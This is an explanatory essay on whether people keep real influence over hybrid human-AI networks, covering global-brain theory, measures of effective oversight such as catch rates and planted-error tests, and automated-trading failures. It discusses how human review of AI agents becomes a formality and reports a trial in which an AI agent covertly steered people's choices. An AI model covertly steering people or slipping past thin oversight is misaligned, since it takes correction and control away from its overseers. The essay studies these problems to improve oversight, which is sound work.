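# Whether Humans Keep Real Influence Inside Hybrid Human-AI Networks

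## The claim that networked intelligence keeps people in the loop

A hybrid human-AI network is a set of people and AI systems whose linked actions produce outcomes that no member produces alone. One example is traffic in a city where most drivers use a navigation app. The drivers' phones send their speeds to the app, which estimates where the roads are slow and suggests routes. Most drivers take those routes, and their new positions change the app's next suggestions. Sometimes the result is a long evening queue down a narrow residential street, which the drivers and the software produced together although no driver wanted it and no engineer planned it.

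A person is *in the loop* when they must act before a system's decision takes effect. For example, a navigation app may propose a detour and wait for the driver to accept. A person is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while they watch and can step in. In this case, the app changes the route and the driver can change it back. The difference matters more with *AI agents*, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions as well as answer questions. Someone who tells an agent to arrange a journey may approve each booking and payment, watch them go through, or find out afterwards.

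Common usage is looser than this. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "human-in-the-loop" as an approach in which people take part in a system's operation by giving feedback, validating output, making decisions or labelling data. They trace the phrase to several fields, where the human's job was to prevent harm (aviation), authorise consequential actions (autonomous weapons) or supply interactions for further training a model (machine learning). By this usage, a pilot who can take back the controls and a worker who labels photographs are both "in the loop", although only the pilot can influence where the machine goes.

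The ambiguity matters for a hopeful view of superintelligence held by several theorists. They think any intelligence far beyond the human level will be a network of many connected people and machines, and that people will continue to take part in its decisions because they are part of the network.

### Heylighen's argument from contact with the world

Much of this view comes from research on the *global brain*, the idea that people, computers and the links between them form one distributed intelligence. In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, the Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen traces the idea back through H. G. Wells's "world brain" of the 1930s to Herbert Spencer's nineteenth-century comparison of society to an organism. Heylighen is also the idea's main living advocate, and he argued for people's place in the network in a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers.

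*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) examines the "intelligence explosion" that the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965. A machine that far surpassed people in every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could build a better one still. People would start this process but then have no further part in it. Heylighen replied in *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012) that intelligence depends on rich contact with the world, because a mind has to sense, act and discover its mistakes. A program reasoning in isolation lacks this contact, while people have it and already use the internet to share what they notice and care about. He concluded that a superhuman intelligence would have to grow in a network that includes people.

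His evidence was the search engine. Its software has no independent measure of which pages are worth reading, so it relies on the choices of millions of people. Heylighen and his student Johan Bollen had designed a similar mechanism in the 1990s, which Heylighen explains in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ* (2000). When a user opens two pages within a short interval, the software strengthens the hyperlink between them, or creates one if none exists. Each page shows only the links above a minimum weight, so links that readers neglect may eventually disappear. The structure of the web comes to follow what readers look for without anyone voting on it.

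In the FAQ, Heylighen writes that the global brain is "controlled by all the people that are part of it", much as consumer demand controls what a market supplies, and that the network would cease to exist if people stopped using it. He also predicts, without qualification, that "Control will always remain in human hands." Yet he also writes that no person, organisation or computer is in control, and that the network's decisions will in practice be too complex for a single person to comprehend.

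These statements can all be true if everyone shares control and no individual has it, as with prices. But this is a weak form of control. Heylighen grants that markets also produce slumps and pollution, which no consumer chose, and he suggests that a supranational body may occasionally have to intervene. Withdrawal, the other means of control, also looks weak on his own account. He expects people and groups who join the network to gain so large an advantage that the rest must imitate them or fall behind. If so, a person who left alone would fall behind without changing the network, and only a mass departure would affect it.

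In his reply to Chalmers, Heylighen conceded that the need for individual humans may diminish in the longer term, and that there will be no clear moment of change. This weakens the argument considerably. If people keep control because the network needs them, their control lasts only as long as the need does. Without a clear moment of change, nothing in particular would prompt them to notice that they had lost it.

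Heylighen may well be right that intelligence needs contact with the world, but it no longer follows that this contact has to pass through people. AI agents reach the world through tools and, as Mitchell and colleagues note, carry out many steps without direct human involvement. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) names economic and practical pressure to reduce human-in-the-loop oversight as a significant driver toward autonomy. In August, Axios reported in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) that leading AI builders believe their technology has reached the point where machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. Those builders have an interest in saying so, and their systems are not cut off from the world, since they work on an internet full of human activity.

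### Centaurs and institutions

A newer version of the hopeful view argues from the social character of intelligence instead of from contact. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), all members of a research team at Google, call the picture of a single godlike machine "almost certainly wrong" in their *Science* essay *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation: larger primate groups, then language, then writing, law and bureaucracy. They expect the next leap to come the same way, from "human-AI centaurs", composite actors that are neither purely human nor purely machine. One person may direct many agents, one AI may serve many people, or many of both may work together in shifting arrangements.

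Part of their evidence comes from reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem in text before they answer. The team found that two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, generate something like a debate among different perspectives as they work. The researchers primed and amplified this debate to test whether it mattered, and they report that it accounts for the models' advantage in accuracy on hard problems. If so, the finding supports the thesis that good reasoning is social, but no humans take part in the debate. An intelligence can therefore combine many perspectives without including people, so the claim that people have a place in it needs separate support.

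The essay bases its claim that people stay in the loop on institutions. Developers now align AI systems largely through feedback from human raters. Evans and colleagues compare this method to a parent correcting a child, and they doubt that it can scale to billions of agents. They propose "institutional alignment" instead. A courtroom works because judge, attorney and jury are well-defined roles, whoever fills them, and networks of agents would need digital equivalents, with some roles checking others. Evans and colleagues state the hopeful view most directly in the sentence "Crucially, humans remain in the loop," and add that both people and AI agents will populate these institutions in different roles.

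The essay gives little support for the claim as a forecast. If only the ability to fill a role matters, nothing in the design reserves the role of judge for a person, and the essay's own examples give the checking roles to machines. A labour department's AI audits a company's hiring algorithm, and a court's AI evaluates the risk assessments of an AI in the executive branch. The essay presents the alternative as hopeless, with a financial regulator sending business graduates with spreadsheets to fight collusion among AI-assisted trading platforms. People would also be far outnumbered, since the essay foresees eight billion of them among hundreds of billions and eventually trillions of agents. One trillion would mean 125 agents for each person. The claim makes more sense as a recommendation that people build institutions in which they keep a role. That may be good advice, but it implies that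 their role depends on which institutions they build.

### Hibbard's objection

Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, accepted the idea of a global brain but came to nearly the opposite conclusion about the people in it. In the workshop paper *Network Diameter and Emotional Values in the Global Brain*, he reasons from the geometry of networks, defining a network's diameter as the average shortest distance between two nodes, counted in links. For N nodes with k links each, the diameter is at least approximately log(N) / log(k), so if the network grows while k stays fixed, the diameter grows without limit.

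In brains from mice to whales, Hibbard reports, the number of connections per neuron rises with the number of neurons, keeping the network's diameter at about 2.6. He attributes this to learning, which requires feedback to reach a neuron while the stimulus is still present. People cannot add connections in the same way, because a person can follow only one or two conversations at a time and know about 200 others well. Hibbard allows that human memory can make up for some delay in feedback, but memory is also finite. A global brain that keeps growing and learning must therefore have machines as its largest nodes.

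By Hibbard's formula, a network of eight billion people with 200 links each has a diameter of about 4.3, and a network of a trillion nodes with 200 links each has a diameter of only 5.2. Size alone therefore lengthens paths slowly, and the pressure comes from the demand for short paths. To keep the diameter of a trillion-node network at 2.6, the average node would need about 41,000 links, far more than any person can maintain. Hibbard expected servers that could converse with nearly everyone on Earth at once, which would connect any two people through a machine in about two links.

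Hibbard then infers that such machines, because of their size, will have more influence than humans over the values of the global brain. This step is less secure because connectivity alone doesn't give a machine influence. A telephone exchange has a vast number of links but no effect on what callers say to each other. A large node gains influence when it selects, ranks or rewrites what passes through it. An intelligent server of the kind Hibbard had in mind would do all three, so his conclusion holds for those machines. He also saw an opportunity, since people could design the machines' values to promote human happiness, but he expected corporations and governments to have motives for designing selfish values. In either case, most people's influence would depend on the machines' designers.

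### Presence, need and steering

Hibbard's global brain has people in it everywhere, just as Heylighen's does. Their disagreement becomes easier to see once the hopeful argument stands written out:

1. People are present in the network.
2. The network needs people.
3. Therefore, people steer the network.

The argument is invalid without a further premise, that the members a network cannot do without are the ones who direct it. That premise does not always hold in ordinary institutions. A blood bank cannot work for a month without its donors, but donors do not decide which patients receive the blood. Evans and colleagues give an older example, the Sumerian scribe who ran a grain accounting system without understanding its macroeconomic function. The system needed scribes, but that did not give them a say in its purpose.

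Steering here means having *real influence*: if the person had decided differently, the outcome would have changed in the direction they intended. A driver who ignores a navigation app changes the traffic by one car, but this isn't steering because it doesn't move the traffic towards any pattern the driver had in mind.

By this standard, it takes little to be in the loop. The philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) argues in *From LLMs to the Global Brain* that a person may already be a "dynamical node" of an emerging global brain, giving and receiving feedback, simply by using a phone and logging on to social media. She also points out that parts tend to lose freedom of action when they combine into a larger whole, as cells do in a body. Being part of the system can thus reduce what a person is able to change.

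Being needed matters more, because it can give people leverage. Workers on whom a factory depends can strike, but they must know that it depends on them, be able to stop work together, and be hard to replace. Millions of search users meet at most the first condition, and Heylighen's concession concerns the last. Some kinds of dependence also give living people no leverage. Language models depend on humanity's accumulated writing, but that writing already exists, and the people who wrote it cannot take it back by stopping work.

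A defender of the global brain can reply that the claim was always about collective steering, in which one click changes nothing but the network would follow if everyone chose differently. This is the best reply, and it may be correct for some networks. But it assumes that the signals the network picks up express what people want from it, and often they don't. Schneider describes how social media platforms show people as much emotional material as possible because it keeps them on the platform longer. Users' reactions shape what they see next, so a person who cannot look away from a quarrel gets more quarrels without having wanted any. The company has far greater influence, because it chose time on the platform as the goal. Schneider calls a global brain under an organisation's control "leashed". Some human certainly steers a leashed network, but that does not give influence to the billions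 of people who don't control it.

People can also steer a system that does not need them. A court, for example, may order a company to switch off a system that would run well without judges. So people could in principle keep real influence over a network that no longer depended on them, if something other than dependence secured that influence. Writers on gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence as machines take over the work that institutions used to need people for, doubt that anything would. Experiments on mixed groups of people and machines can measure how much each influences the other.

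Anyone judging whether people steer a particular network must check whether those people can act in time, how much of the activity they see, whether they understand what they approve, and whether their judgement stays independent of the machine's. They must also check whether formal review ever changes an outcome, whether the overseers of AI agents can actually redirect them, and whether human influence survives competition from networks that operate without it.

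## How to tell real influence from formal presence

Because outcomes are rarely certain, it helps to write a person's real influence, the change their decision makes in the direction they intended, as a difference between two probabilities:

influence = P(outcome | the person decides for it) − P(outcome | the person decides against it)

Suppose a bank uses software to recommend which loans to grant, and a loan officer signs every file. If the officer approves a loan, the bank pays it out 95% of the time. If the officer refuses, the bank still pays out 5% of the time because a colleague occasionally steps in. The officer's influence is therefore 0.90. At a second bank, an officer with the same job title also signs every file, but head office then runs the software again and reverses nearly every departure from its recommendation. When the software recommends against a loan, the applicant has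 an 8% chance of getting it if the officer approves and a 5% chance if the officer refuses, so this officer's influence is 0.03. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements like the second bank's, which keep the appearance of human control while weakening it in practice.

The two probabilities must describe what would happen if the officer chose one way or the other in the same case. Past records can be misleading, since the second officer's decisions might match the final outcomes in 99 of 100 cases only because the officer and head office both follow the software.

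The formula also doesn't measure whether people will use the influence they have. An officer at the first bank who signs whatever the software recommends still has an influence of 0.90, because deciding differently would have changed the result, even though the officer never does. To judge whether someone will use their influence, one must also look at the person and the job.

### What an overseer needs

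In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they give four conditions a person must meet to do that.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects, which is roughly what the formula measures. It excludes "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or giving instructions in a workplace that ignores the overseer by default. An unattractive option still counts, so someone who can halt a whole production line has a real choice, even if halting it would be expensive.

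Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, though not necessarily everything, to see that a risk is imminent and which action would avert it. Self-control is the ability to choose any available course of action and carry it through. An exhausted person may lack it. So may someone who monitors a fleet of autonomous vehicles that almost never goes wrong, if the work is so dull that anyone's mind would wander. Finally, the overseer needs fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees a university's admissions software could meet the other three conditions and use those abilities to overturn the high rankings of applicants of colour.

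Sterz and colleagues point out that the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for an outcome, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. On this account, a reviewer who has no time to look or no working way to object is neither an effective overseer nor morally responsible, even if the organisation appointed them in order to have someone to blame.

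The conditions can also work against each other. Making overseers accountable may keep them attentive, but if they must file a report each time they override the system, some will let errors pass to avoid explaining themselves. All four conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues don't specify how much of each is enough in a given setting. Their list is therefore useful for finding out why oversight fails, but not how often.

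### Control without an overseer

An older account comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where governments and campaigners demanded "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that being in the loop is not enough, because a person in the loop might only press a button by reflex when a light goes on. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

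Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that it would have behaved differently if either had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure with an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. Most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow, so it learned to look for snow. Its answers were mostly right, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon could similarly hit the right targets for a while without responding to what makes them legitimate.

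Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system both can understand its capabilities and likely effects and may rightly be held responsible for them. In one example, the programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The weapon is therefore outside meaningful human control, even though nobody has misused anything.

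The two accounts differ most in what they assess. Sterz and colleagues assess a particular person who supervises the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven assess the system together with everyone behind it, including designers and legislators, so they can accept that humans have control even when no operator is present. They might count a self-driving car as under human control if it reliably follows the traffic rules a society has set and someone meets the tracing condition, whereas Sterz and colleagues would find no overseer to assess.

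The two accounts also treat bad intentions differently. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it and is therefore culpable. By Sterz and colleagues' standard, the same commander fails as an overseer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's older account is closer to real influence here, since a person can control a system and use it to do terrible things.

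But its breadth makes it easy to satisfy in a large network. A system may track only the reasons of one company or one regulator. Schneider's "leashed" global brain might meet the condition by tracking its owner's reasons alone. Anyone who claims that humans control a network must therefore specify which humans and what they can change.

### Single decisions, rules and the off switch

People can influence a system by changing a single decision, changing the rules or thresholds behind many decisions, or determining whether the system runs at all. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe a hospital where software estimates the probability of bleeding in each head scan. A radiologist who corrects a report affects one patient. If the hospital lowered the alarm threshold from 50% to 40%, the software would also raise an alarm for every scan scored in between. A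 clinical lead can suspend the software for the conditions it handles badly.

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight similarly, into real-time work on single outputs, systemic work such as retraining the software when its performance drifts, and compliance work that enforces laws and contracts. The same person may have a lot of influence at one level and none at another. The radiologist may be free to rewrite any report but have no say over the threshold, while the clinical lead can stop the software but doesn't know which of this morning's reports is wrong.

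Influence over rules reaches much further than influence over single cases, but it is slower and depends on information from the people who handle those cases. A committee that could restrict the software will have little reason to do so if the radiologists have stopped noticing its mistakes.

Human influence can differ greatly from one level to another, as it does at the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, estimates from the companies' own disclosures that human safety review covers less than 0.01% of the activity of their internal AI agents. Yet people at these companies still set the broad research directions and make the consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model. An observer could therefore conclude that people there have almost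 no influence or nearly all of it, depending on whether they looked only at single actions or only at major decisions.

Decisions at the top can become formalities too. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had covertly been assigned to favour. To measure the agent's influence, we would also need to know how often people would have chosen that option unaided, and subtract that from the 86%.

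### Control of the AI, or of what people care about

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, start from the things people want, such as food and friendship, and treat controlling a machine as only one possible way to get them. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people could keep control of what they care about without directly controlling the AI. They could also lose it without any AI taking over, for example if AI-generated fake evidence overwhelmed the courts.

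The argument corrects the mistake of measuring people's influence over the machine rather than over the outcome that matters. For example, a town's supermarkets might order their stock through software that nobody there understands. If the town can switch to another supplier when the shelves are empty, it still has influence over its food. To measure that influence, we should compare the probability that food arrives if the town acts with the probability that it arrives if the town doesn't.

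Chin and colleagues do not count people as controlling an outcome that would happen whatever anyone did. People want the sun to rise and it does, but they do not control the sunrise. By the same reasoning, residents would not control a network that fed the town well regardless of what they decided. They would have what they wanted, but if they came to want something else, nothing would change. To have control, people need some way to change the result, even if it is through a rival supplier or a law rather than the AI itself. They may have fewer of these ways as AI systems take over more of the suppliers and the work of enforcing the laws.

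Chin and colleagues leave it to the context and whoever sets the goals to determine what counts as plausible and reliable, so people who had learned to want only what the network already supplied might appear to be fully in control. Chin and colleagues do count damage to people's ability to set goals as a loss of control, which answers the worry in principle, but in practice it would be hard to tell such people from satisfied ones.

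### Override rate and catch rate

For single decisions, the easiest figure to collect is the *override rate*, the share of the machine's outputs that people reject or change, but it is a poor measure of influence. Suppose a machine proposes 1,000 actions, 10 of them bad, and two reviewers each have an override rate of 3%. One rejects all 10 bad actions and 20 good ones, while the other rejects 30 actions at random.

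| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Actions rejected | 30 | 30 |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Bad actions stopped, out of 10 | 10 | 0.3 on average |
| Catch rate | 100% | 3% |
| Good actions rejected, out of 990 | 20 | 29.7 on average |

The *catch rate* is the share of the machine's errors that people stop. The random reviewer has a 3% chance of rejecting any given action, so on average this reviewer would stop 10 × 0.03 = 0.3 of the 10 bad actions in a batch. In about three batches out of four, this reviewer would stop none.

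Both reviewers have full causal power, since an action goes ahead if they approve it and stops if they reject it. But they differ in how much they reduce the chance that a bad action goes ahead. The careful reviewer reduces it from 100% to 0%, and the random reviewer reduces it to 97%.

More elaborate measures can miss this as well. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use information theory to calculate the human's share in determining what a combined system does. Their score is the uncertainty about the final action that remains once the automation's part is known, divided by the total uncertainty. A score of 0 means the automation fully determines the final action. If the machine recommended all 1,000 actions in the same way, both reviewers would score 1, because only their choices would decide which actions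 went ahead. The score doesn't measure how well the reviewers choose, so it has to be read alongside a measure that does.

Comparing the override rate with the machine's error rate exposes a reviewer who approves everything. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on software that AI models build and test, points out that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing. But the comparison doesn't expose the random reviewer, whose 3% override rate is well above the machine's 1% error rate.

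A higher override rate is not necessarily an improvement either, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) also warns. If the random reviewer became more suspicious and rejected 300 actions at random, the catch rate would rise to 30%, but 297 of the rejected actions would be good. Signal detection theory distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well a reviewer tells flawed work from sound work, from the criterion, which is how much evidence of a problem they need before they reject it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies this distinction to language models that check recommendations, but it fits people equally well.

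The usual formula for sensitivity is z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where the false-alarm rate is the share of good actions rejected and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The random reviewer scores 0 whether they reject 30 actions or 300. A reviewer who also rejected 30 actions, or 3%, but caught 9 of the 10 bad ones would score about 3.3. A high approval rate, such as that of coding agent users, therefore can't show by itself whether anyone is checking.

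### Tests that measure influence

In real work nobody has a list of the 10 bad actions, so the catch rate has to come from a test. Asking the reviewers is not a good substitute, although people's impressions carry some information. In the drone-oversight experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. But Douer and Meyer (2019) note in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* that people may perceive their contribution differently from what it was. *READY or Not* (2026), on deploying AI agents in companies, sensibly recommends either measuring the success rate of human review or stating openly that it is an assumption.

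The most direct way to estimate a catch rate is to **plant known errors** in ordinary work and count how many the reviewers stop. Pistillo and colleagues describe two precedents. The US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto the live X-ray images that airport screeners watch, and clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients. Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and count the share that gets past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. For major decisions, they would plant flawed proposals. Apollo Research has already tested automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI by planting failures, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers behind those monitors.

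Of 100 planted errors, the careful reviewer would stop nearly all and the random reviewer about three. The testers must also count the good actions rejected, or a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. In a small test, a reviewer who catches all 10 planted errors could still be missing about a quarter of such errors in the long run.

The test also covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant, and new kinds may look nothing like them. Pistillo and colleagues add that reviewers who suspect a test behave differently, so the results probably overstate everyday performance. Records of real defects can fill part of the gap because they include errors that no tester imagined, though not those that nobody has found yet. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording whether each defect in AI-generated work was found during review, after review or only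 once the work was in use. Testers also need to follow each rejection of a planted error through to its result, because a reviewer like the officer at the second bank could notice every bad recommendation and still change almost nothing.

One test is to have the reviewer record a verdict before seeing the machine's answer and make a final decision afterwards. The useful cases are those where the first verdict differs from the machine's answer. If the reviewer switches to the machine's answer in 95 out of 100 such cases, that answer in effect determines the decision. Recording a verdict first also guards against an effect described by Sterz and colleagues, in which a judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant becomes more likely to notice the facts that fit it.

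Switching may be right, however, if the machine is usually correct, so the test needs a reliable record of the right answers to show whether the reviewer adds anything. The test can also change the behavior it measures, because people who have to think first may rely less on the machine than usual. The reviewer's first verdict may also be less independent than it looks. Douer and Meyer ask what share of responsibility a person has when all their information comes through the system. A reviewer who sees only the evidence the machine selected can disagree with its conclusion but has no basis for questioning its choice of evidence.

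**Removing the reviewer.** An organisation can send a random sample of cases through without review and compare their results with those of the reviewed cases. This test comes closest to the counterfactual definition and fits the standard of Gaube and colleagues, who judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. It also measures the effect of the whole arrangement, including rejections that somebody later reverses.

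This method may let harm through, which rules it out for many medical and military uses unless the unreviewed decisions stay in a simulation. It also needs a very large number of cases if errors are rare or the reviewer's effect is small. In the example above, 1,000 actions with the careful reviewer and 1,000 without would usually be enough to reveal the difference. Detecting the random reviewer's effect, 9.7 bad actions per thousand instead of 10, would take about 1.7 million actions in each group by the usual statistical standards.

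A short trial can also miss influence that works slowly. Colleagues who prepare cases carefully because they expect a review may keep doing so for months after the reviews stop, and a reviewer's earlier complaints may already have improved the rules. Above all, the trial measures only what happens while it lasts, so someone whose job is to shut the system down in an emergency will seem to have no influence if no emergency occurs.

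## Checking speed: whether people can act in time

An emergency stop gives a person influence only if they have time to use it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that because people act slowly, "our effective control of our machines may be nullified." He gave the example of a driver whose car hits a wall before they can react to what they see and stop.

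Wiener argued that if people understand a machine only after it has finished its task, they can criticise what it did but cannot change it. He accepted that people can perhaps eventually understand any machine they build, but he rejected the common view that they can always interfere with it.

Someone may also have the power to stop a machine but not know when to use it. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which patients may have sound muscles but cannot stand because they cannot sense where their limbs are. An operator with a working off switch is in a similar position if the machine processes data faster than the operator can follow. By the standard of Sterz and colleagues, this operator has causal power but no epistemic access.

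A *speed mismatch* exists when the machine part of a network acts faster than people can notice, understand and respond. The machine does not have to be fast in absolute terms. Wiener imagined the owner of an automated bottle factory who goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production.

### The time budget

A simple formula shows what a slow response costs:

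loss = rate of damage × (time to detect + time to understand + time to act)

Suppose a burst pipe leaks 20 litres of water a minute into a house. The owner takes 5 minutes to notice, 10 minutes to find the source and 1 minute to close the valve. By then, 20 × 16 = 320 litres have leaked. If the floor can absorb only 100 litres before it is ruined, the owner has 100 / 20 = 5 minutes for all three steps, and noticing the leak takes all of that time.

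Speeding up the slowest step can save the most time. A better valve would save this owner at most a minute, while an alarm on the floor could save five. Similarly, people may discover an AI agent's misbehaviour long after it happened, when a quick off switch does little good.

The formula assumes that damage builds up at a steady rate and that the action works. Two failures in automated trading show what happens when these assumptions do not hold.

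### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The E-mini trades only electronically, and each contract was then worth about $50,000.

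Share indices had already fallen more than 4% that day. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the sale took about 20 minutes. The company had made a sale of similar size before, partly by hand and partly with programs that took price and time into account, and that sale took more than five hours, according to the report's summary in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

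High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers, but they could not hold much of what they bought. *The Flash Crash*, a 2017 study of the E-mini's trading records by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, identified 16 such accounts among more than 15,000. Together these 16 never held more than about 4,000 contracts, compared with the 75,000 on offer.

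The fast traders therefore began to pass contracts among themselves. The SEC and CFTC staffs found that in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, these traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This raised the trading volume, which the fund's program used to set its selling pace. For every 1,000 contracts traded, the program could sell another 90, even if no new buyer had arrived.

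By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen 5.1% in a little over 13 minutes. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of that morning's level. At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and then rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. The fund's program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

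The fund's staff had 13 minutes in which prices were visibly falling and their own program was selling, which was enough time for an attentive person who understood the program to stop it. Only the last few seconds fit the journalist Kevin Drum's (2010) description of such events as not "even happening at human speeds anymore." The hard part was recognizing that the program was making the fall worse, which staff could not tell from falling prices alone on a bad day.

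The five-second pause gave nobody enough time to work out what had happened, but it helped because orders could build up while trading was stopped. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The exchange then matched the orders in an auction at a single price, as it does at the start of each day. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with letting traders supply the missing buy orders. Many of those traders must have been programs, because few people can read a market and place an order in five seconds.

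People had more say in the next part of the crash, and it went worse. Many trading firms' systems had paused automatically when prices moved too far, which left staff to decide whether to continue. Some firms withdrew from the market. The SEC and CFTC staffs report that others went back to trading by hand but could cover only some of their usual securities, because they could not keep up with a nearly tenfold rise in volume. With so few buyers left, more than 20,000 trades across over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

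Each firm's staff had real influence over what their own firm risked, and leaving the market was a sensible use of it. But nobody at those firms wanted shares in sound companies to sell for pennies. Exchanges later cancelled trades made at the most extreme prices, which they could do because a trade is a reversible record. When people can undo damage, they have far longer to act than the formula gives.

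Researchers still disagree about how much each party contributed to the crash. In a 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause it but made it worse by selling ahead of slower traders when buyers were scarcest. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London-based trader, with placing large orders he meant to cancel, and said that this had contributed to the crash. The crash lasted 36 minutes, but the official report came out nearly five months later and the charges nearly five years later. This delay fits Wiener's expectation that understanding would come long after the task was over.

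### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The time budget is easier to apply to the failure at Knight Capital, an American broker, than to the Flash Crash, because the damage came from one firm instead of spreading across thousands. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes in detail what went wrong on 1 August 2012.

Knight used an automated router to split each customer's order into smaller orders and send them to exchanges. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had originally stopped Power Peg once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not check whether Power Peg still worked without it.

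In July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace an old function called Power Peg, and reused the setting that had once switched it on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, orders carrying the reused setting reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market without counting how many had been filled.

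The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or some 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions, an average of about $10 million for each minute of trading.

This average gives only a rough sense of how much time Knight's staff had, since the loss also depended on the prices at which the firm later closed the positions. If they had disconnected the router after five minutes, the loss at this rate would have been about $51 million. To keep the loss below $10 million, they would have had to detect the problem, understand it and act within a minute.

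Each step took longer than it should have.

From 8:01 a.m., one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled." Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The market opened at 9:30, so someone who read the first email had 89 minutes to act before the losses began. The difference in speed between machines and people therefore does not explain the whole failure.

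After the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in an internal account. The account held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where these had come from. Their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so anyone using it had to remember them. It also lagged and became less accurate during heavy trading, when Knight most needed it.

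Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, and its technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Orders reaching those servers then activated Power Peg there as well, and the damage grew faster. The technicians could change the outcome, but they made it worse because they misunderstood the fault, so this was not real influence.

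Even with perfect monitoring, people at Knight would have had very little time to act. The account had a position limit of $2 million, which nothing enforced automatically. Knight's unwanted positions totalled $6.65 billion and grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. If all of them had passed through that account at this pace, they would have exceeded the limit in less than a second, too fast for a person watching the screen to enforce it.

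### Events shorter than a human reaction

Some price movements are over before anyone can notice them. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for crashes and spikes that lasted less than 1.5 seconds (*Abrupt Rise of New Machine Ecology Beyond Human Response Time*, 2013). An event counted if the price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8%. They found 18,520 such events, about 14 per trading day.

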